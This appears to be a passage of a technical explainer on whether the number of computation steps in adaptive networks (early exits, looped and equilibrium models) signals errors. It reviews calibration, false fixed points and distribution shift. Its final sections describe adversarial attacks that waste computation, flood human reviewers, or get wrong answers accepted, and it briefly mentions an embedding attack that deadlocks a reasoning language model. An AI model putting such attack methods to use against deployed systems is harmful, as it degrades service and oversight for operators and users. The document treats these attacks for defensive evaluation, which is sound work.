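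Some programs force an answer instead. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, inserted the end-of-thinking marker after 2,048 tokens and allowed 512 more, but still had to discard about 10% of the texts from two reasoning models. Forced answers also belong in a separate group, because the program sets their length. The paper's own signal, how uncertainty rises and falls over the text, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on school word problems from the first 300 tokens, so a warning can be given before the text is complete.

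Finally, the developer has to repeat the test on new labelled data whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes. Althoubi's six-signal combination improved on agreement by an average of 0.012 across all five benchmarks, but showed no average improvement across the four not used to fit it.

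## Inputs answered wrongly in few steps or correctly in many

A limit on the step count can let wrong answers through (missed errors) and reject correct ones (false alarms). In the earlier example of 1,000 test inputs, rejecting every answer that took six or more steps produced 42 missed errors and 92 false alarms. Raising the limit gives fewer false alarms but more missed errors, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both, the developer has to find out why some wrong answers take few steps and some correct answers take many.

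A person who reviews the refused inputs can find the false alarms but not the missed errors, which are among the accepted answers. The log doesn't reveal them either, because a wrong answer after two steps has the same step count as a right answer after two steps. The developer therefore also has to check a random sample of the accepted answers. If a person checks 300 of them and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate of accepted answers is about 1%.

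### Early exits that are confident and wrong

An early-exit network misses an error when an early classifier gives a high probability to the wrong class. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, looked for this in BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, as it judged whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. At the first three layers, the probability of the right answer was mostly near 0.5. By the fourth layer, the probabilities were further from 0.5, and the wrong answer had a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of the inputs. With an exit threshold of 0.7, any of these inputs that reached layer 4 would stop there with the wrong answer and a low layer count.

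An input that looks easy can still be answered wrongly in few steps. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat et al., 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a snake against a simple background with no distracting objects. Several early classifiers in the paper's image network misclassify it with high confidence, so with a confidence threshold of 0.75 the network stops at layer 5 and outputs the wrong label.

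On a labelled test set, this fault appears as a high error rate among inputs answered in few steps. Suppose the first exit answers 400 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 wrong, while later exits answer the other 600 and get 10 wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but the first exit is wrong 10% of the time and the later exits less than 2%. If the warning score is whether the network continued past the first exit, its AUROC is 0.29, and a user who trusted the fast answers more would be worse off than one who ignored the step count.

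Mofakhami and colleagues replace the confidence threshold with an accuracy threshold. On held-out data, they divide each exit's answers into 50 ranges of confidence and record the accuracy in each range. The network then stops at the first exit where the recorded accuracy for the range containing its answer's confidence reaches a target. For example, answers with a confidence of 0.93 might be right 80% of the time at exit 1 and 95% at exit 3. With a target of 90%, the network would continue past exit 1 at that confidence but stop at exit 3. Some ranges contain few examples, so a second version first averages each example's result with those of the 150 examples nearest to it in confidence.

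Bajpai and Hanawal instead multiply the confidence by a reliability score between 0 and 1. A small network learns to give high scores to answers with a low loss, with a constraint that stops it from scoring every answer as unreliable. If the confidence is 0.95 and the reliability is 0.6, the product is 0.57, which is below a threshold of 0.8, so the input continues to the next layer. On six text tasks, their full method, which also adjusts the threshold during use, was slightly more accurate than running all 24 layers and 1.85 times as fast.

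Both corrections can make an overconfident exit stricter, but they use only the class probabilities at that exit, so they can't separate its wrong answers from equally confident right ones. In a task with two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so two inputs with the same predicted class and confidence at the same exit get the same reliability score, even if one answer is right and the other is wrong.

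With risk control, the developer instead chooses the lowest exit threshold for which the upper bound on the error rate is within a set limit, as with the refusal rules tested earlier. The limit applies to all answers together, so the network in the example could satisfy a limit of 7% while a tenth of its fastest answers were wrong. A developer who wants to use the count as a warning should therefore calculate a separate bound for each count.

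### Why calibrated exits can still stop at the wrong time

Many developers try to correct overconfident exits by calibrating each one, usually with temperature scaling. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough. An exit that gives every answer the same confidence, like the stock-market classifier with its 0.95, can be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on that confidence can pick out the inputs that need more computation. If every exit instead gave the exact probability of each class for each input, all the exits would agree and the later ones would be useless. Calibration also doesn't take into account whether a later exit would do better.

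Their experiments support the argument. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error of one network's exits from 0.21 to 0.02, but accuracy at a quarter of the full computation rose only from 71.4% to 71.9%. When the researchers deliberately made the calibrated exits overconfident, the trade-off between accuracy and computation improved.

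They propose stopping instead when the current answer is right or when no later exit would be right either. A small network at each exit learns to predict whether either case holds, using the class probabilities from all the exits so far. Accuracy with a quarter of the computation rose to 73.3%. This rule is sensible for saving computation, but it changes what a low count means, as an example with 100 inputs and four exits shows.

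| Inputs | Number | Count if the network stops only when right | Count if it also stops when no exit will be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit is right | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the fourth exit is right | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| No exit is right | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Accuracy is 90% with either rule, and the average step count falls from 1.6 to 1.3. But the AUROC of the step count falls from 0.94 to 0.44, because the hopeless inputs now stop as early as the easy ones. Real stopping rules are less accurate than these, so the change would be smaller. A developer who adopts the new rule should log the classifier's confidence beside the stopping score. A high stopping score with low confidence would suggest that the network stopped because more steps were unlikely to help.

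### States that settle on a wrong answer

A network that repeats the same layers can also stop early because it has reached a false fixed point, a state that no longer changes although its answer is wrong. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied these states in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that solves 55% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. The network updates its internal state in rounds called segments, and a halting unit can end the run after any segment.

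The loss averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly from one segment to the next, but in single runs it drops quickly at first and then stays nearly level for many segments. After that, it either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches zero. Ren and Liu distinguish four patterns. The counts in the table assume that the halting unit doesn't stop on a wrong grid.

| Pattern | Movement of the state | Count | Answer |
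|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | Settles within a few segments | Low | Right |
| Late success | Stays near a wrong state, then jumps | High | Right |
| Wandering failure | Drifts or oscillates | At the cap | Wrong |
| Trapped failure | Settles on a wrong state | At the cap | Wrong |

For one puzzle, the network was started from many different states around the right and wrong fixed points. It reached the solution in one or two segments when it started nearer the right one, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for a large and variable number of segments, or permanently.

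To see why the network might get stuck, Ren and Liu counted how often a proposed grid breaks the rules of Sudoku:

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_{u} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(\text{count}(d, u) - 1,\ 0\big).$$

Here $u$ runs over all rows, columns and boxes, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times the digit $d$ appears in $u$. A solved grid scores 0. Changing one of its 5s to a 7 raises the score to 3, because one row, one column and one box each now have an extra 7. Moving from the wrong fixed point to the right one first raised the score slightly, then lowered it to zero. Ren and Liu caution that it is premature to conclude that the network minimizes this score.

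In a trapped run, the residual is small, as it would be for a correct answer, but the step count keeps growing. If the stopping rule were a residual test, the run would end soon after the state settled, so the count would also be low and neither measure would reveal the error. A halting unit trained to detect correct answers would keep the run going to the cap. The conventional flow model's residual had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, which shows that convergence can be uninformative when training has not linked it to correctness.

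Late successes cause false alarms because the network takes many steps but answers correctly. If the residual is logged at every step, a late success should show a long stretch of small values, then a spike, then small values again. A trapped run has no spike after it settles. Its residuals resemble those of a quick success, so the log also needs to include the halting scores to tell the two apart.

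Ren and Liu reduced the number of trapped runs by giving the network several different attempts at each puzzle. They swapped digits throughout the grid, for instance turning every 3 into a 7 and every 7 into a 3, which gives an equivalent puzzle that the network treats as new. They also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. They took the majority vote of the runs that halted before the cap as the answer and counted the other runs as failures.

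| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original network | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Exchanged digits | 73.2% |
| All three | 96.9% |

For a photograph, a developer could try mirrored or slightly cropped copies in the same way. Extra runs remove most of the advantage of a signal that needs only one run, but the developer does not have to do them for every input.

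The original network had a different fault on easier puzzles. It had trained only on very hard ones, and on nearly complete grids it often found the solution in the first segments and then replaced it with a wrong one, which is a form of overthinking. It kept the right answer on only about 75% of such puzzles and sometimes failed when a single cell was empty. Both problems disappeared after the network also trained on partly solved puzzles. Effort on these grids depended more on the network's training data than on the grids' difficulty.

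### More loops without a better warning

*SanSi* tests whether a network that revises its answer several times has a final confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones much better than its first. The test uses the eight-loop decision model on 8,879 questions that each have one correct option.

| Measure | After loop 1 | After loop 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, right answers | 0.769 | 0.869 |
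| Mean confidence, wrong answers | 0.567 | 0.660 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.760 | 0.795 |

Over the whole test set, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 72.0%, so the loops corrected many errors. But confidence rose by almost the same amount on right and wrong answers, and it became only slightly better at signaling likely errors. After the last loop, about one in five wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.9.

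The loop at which an answer stops changing is more closely related to correctness. Answers that never changed after the first loop were right 82.2% of the time, while those that changed at the last loop were right only 35.6% of the time. A late change is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer. The absence of a late change is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because 56.7% of all answers never changed, and the wrong ones among them make up about 10% of all answers and more than a third of the errors. A warning based on late changes would miss all of these errors.

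More loops probably wouldn't correct most of these errors. Of the questions the model got wrong at the last loop, it had got 60.9% wrong at every loop, although it sometimes moved from one wrong option to another. On one science question, it gave the same wrong option a probability of 0.96 to 0.99 at every loop. A larger model answered that question correctly, which suggests that the smaller one lacked the knowledge. A developer needs labels or a different model's answers to find such errors in a log.

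The loops did help the model detect missing evidence. On 382 questions from which the researchers had removed a key fact, the share that the model answered firmly fell from 27.1% after one loop to 17.5% after eight. Averaging the probabilities from all eight loops also reduced the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044, with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging can do little about an answer that was wrong and confident at every loop.

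### Clear inputs that take many steps

False alarms often come from inputs that are rare but clear. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) observed in *A Panda?* that photographs with many similar examples in the training set need fewer layers than less typical ones. A sharp photograph of a hairless cat might take six steps just because most of the training cats had fur.

Suppose a test set contains 20 such photographs, and the network takes six steps on each and labels 19 correctly. A rule that refuses any answer reaching six steps would reject 19 right answers to catch one error. The error rate here is 5%, compared with 28% for the answers that took six or seven steps in the earlier example. In the log, these photographs would have high step counts and high final confidence, and they would resemble one another.

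If the developer can identify the group in advance, they can give it its own limit, but 20 photographs are too few to set one. With one error in 20, the true error rate could be from 0.1% to 25%. Adding more photographs of hairless cats to the training set is a better remedy, because it should lower both the step counts and the error rate.

Ambiguous inputs produce a different kind of false alarm. When a stroke is halfway between a 1 and a 7 and the network's guess happens to match the recorded label, the test treats a high step count as a false alarm, although the warning was reasonable. The log would show the same two classes sharing most of the probability at every exit. A developer who collects several people's labels for each input can count these cases separately. *SanSi* also used such labels in training, with the distribution of people's answers as the target instead of one correct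 option. An application could also report both digits instead of refusing to answer.

Some apparent fast errors also come from wrong labels. If a clear photograph has the wrong label, a network that quickly classifies it correctly will be marked wrong. The developer should check the fast errors by hand before changing the stopping rule.

### Limits that no longer fit

A limit on the count can also stop working when the data or settings change. Bajpai and Hanawal tested this by adding random noise to photographs and having a model trained only on clean photographs write captions for them. Caption quality is a standard score for overlap with human-written captions, and speed is relative to a model that runs every layer. BEEM is an older early-exit method with a fixed threshold.

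| Noise level | Quality, every layer | Quality, BEEM | Speed, BEEM | Quality, adaptive threshold | Speed, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 38.6 | 1.60 | 41.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 39.8 | 34.7 | 1.71 | 38.2 | 1.77 |
| 1.0 | 36.4 | 30.6 | 1.82 | 35.0 | 1.81 |

As the noise increased, the captions got worse and the model stopped earlier. A warning based on a high count would therefore have appeared less often as errors became more common. The adaptive threshold preserved more of the captions' quality, but the model still stopped earlier on noisier photographs, so the threshold improved the captions more than the signal. These results are averages for each noise level, so they don't show whether the count still ranked photographs correctly within a level.

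Changes to the solver can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of an equilibrium network, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the slower input's step count from 21 to 31. A limit of 25 steps would accept that input before the change and reject it afterwards, although the network's answer is probably the same.

Retraining can have a still larger effect. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained equilibrium networks on deliberately altered photographs to make the networks harder to fool. In one version, with eight solver iterations, the residual never fell below 0.75 of the state's size. Another version, which differed in how the program calculated the training updates, reached 0.04. A residual limit of 0.1 would reject typical inputs to the first network and accept those to the second, even though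 both classified about 78% of unaltered photographs correctly.

The developer should therefore repeat the labelled test after any change to the network or its settings, as with limits on the length of written reasoning. Between tests, shifts in the daily share of refused inputs give some warning that the data has changed. A sudden fall needs as much attention as a rise, because the model may be stopping earlier on inputs it handles badly. Adjusting the limit automatically to keep the share constant would hide both rises and falls.

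### Inputs altered by an attacker

So far, nobody has tried to make the step count misleading. An attacker might do so to waste computation, to flood reviewers with false alarms, or to get a wrong answer accepted with a normal count. According to *MOAT* (2026), adaptive networks are vulnerable because the amount of computation depends smoothly on the input. A small change to an image can therefore increase the computation, much as a small change can move the image from one class to another.

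Hong and colleagues made the first systematic study of such attacks on early-exit networks in 2020. They altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice and measured accuracy and how early the networks stopped. Their early-exit score is close to 1 if the network stops very early on nearly all inputs and 0 if it never stops early. The table gives results for one network on CIFAR-10.

| Alteration | Early-exit score | Accuracy |
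|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 89% |
| To cause errors at the final exit | 0.79 | 29% |
| To cause errors at all exits | 0.85 | 10% |
| To slow the network | 0.01 | 13% |
| To slow the network but keep its answers right | 0.02 | 81% |

### Wasting computation

The slowdown attack removed 90% to 100% of the savings from early exits in the networks that Hong and colleagues tested. In a system that split the network between a small device and a remote server, it increased latency by 1.5 to 5 times. Training on altered photographs gave limited protection. It raised the early-exit score under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32. On unaltered photographs, however, it lowered the score from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61 and accuracy from 89% to about 72%. Training only on slowdown examples preserved more of the savings but left the network vulnerable to ordinary attacks that cause errors.

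Later attacks targeted other stopping rules. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers that stop when several exits in a row agree. The attack makes successive exits disagree, so replacing a confidence threshold with an agreement rule does not by itself protect a classifier. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), an attacker with full access to a language model made it reach its token limit on all 50 school mathematics problems in a preliminary test.

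Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that such attacks often leave the answer unchanged, so a developer who monitors only accuracy may not notice them, although the log would show more inputs at the cap. As a general defence, the survey proposes limiting the work that enters an expensive stage, since limiting the results that leave it doesn't prevent the work. A step cap bounds the computation in this way but doesn't restore the signal, because all inputs at the cap get the same count.

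### Flooding reviewers with false alarms

The last row of Hong and colleagues' table is the clearest example of false alarms caused by an attacker. The network stopped early on almost none of the altered photographs, although it classified 81% of them correctly. A system that sent every photograph with a high step count to a person would have sent nearly all of them.

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which a small network on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the photograph to a larger network on a shared server, so each photograph takes in effect one or two steps. Small alterations raised the share of photographs sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. The attacker doesn't need to know how the device's network works, because in the weakest version of the attack, observing whether a photograph went to the server was enough.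 Response times could reveal this, since the larger network took about 27 milliseconds and the smaller one just over one.

The damage depends on spare capacity. If reviewers can handle a share $c$ of all inputs, the system normally flags a share $q$, and it flags every altered input, then the reviewers reach their limit when altered inputs make up a share

$$\varphi = \frac{c - q}{1 - q}.$$

In the server experiment, with $c$ at 0.73 and $q$ at 0.46, this share was about one half. A team of human reviewers would usually have less spare capacity. If the system flags 50 of 1,000 inputs a day and the team can check 100, about 53 altered inputs are enough to use up its time.

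Gu and colleagues tested twelve filters that clean up a photograph before classification, but attacks adapted to those filters defeated them. Their own defence limits how many photographs each user can send to the server and reserves capacity for users who have logged in. When a user exceeds the limit, the system returns the small network's answer. An attacker with many accounts can get around a per-user limit, and a shared limit on all anonymous users also rejects legitimate requests and lowers accuracy. If the reviewers were people, the same policy would let some real errors through unchecked whenever the queue was full. *GateDrain* didn't test human review, so it doesn't show how well people would cope with such an attack.

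### Getting a wrong answer at a normal count

An attacker who only wants a wrong answer may not need to control the number of steps. In Hong and colleagues' table, the alterations that caused errors left the early-exit score unchanged or raised it. When the attack targeted all the exits, accuracy fell to 10% and the network stopped earlier than on unaltered photographs. Hong and colleagues explain that the exits assigned high confidence to the wrong class, so the stopping rule worked normally. Under a warning based on a high step count, these photographs would on average have looked safer than the originals.

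That experiment tested the attack on the answer, not on a system that refuses answers with high counts. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than the count, but their work shows how a weak test can make a defence look good. Under a standard attack, one equilibrium network classified 38% of photographs correctly from its final state and 75% from an early state, so stopping early seemed to protect it. When the researchers attacked the intermediate states instead, accuracy from the early state fell to 12%. A developer who tests a count, or a comparison between early and late answers, should likewise use an attack that targets that signal.

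Training on altered photographs helps only a little here too. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy under the attack on the final exit from 29% to 38%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by the same amount as before. Random checks of accepted answers would reveal a large attack but could easily miss a few altered inputs.

A second network with a different design may be a better check. When Hong and colleagues altered photographs to slow one network, its accuracy fell from 88% to 13%, while the accuracy of a network with a different design fell from 85% to 73% on the same photographs. The two networks would therefore have disagreed on most of them. An attacker who knows about the second network could try to fool both, so this check needs to be tested against an attack designed for the pair.
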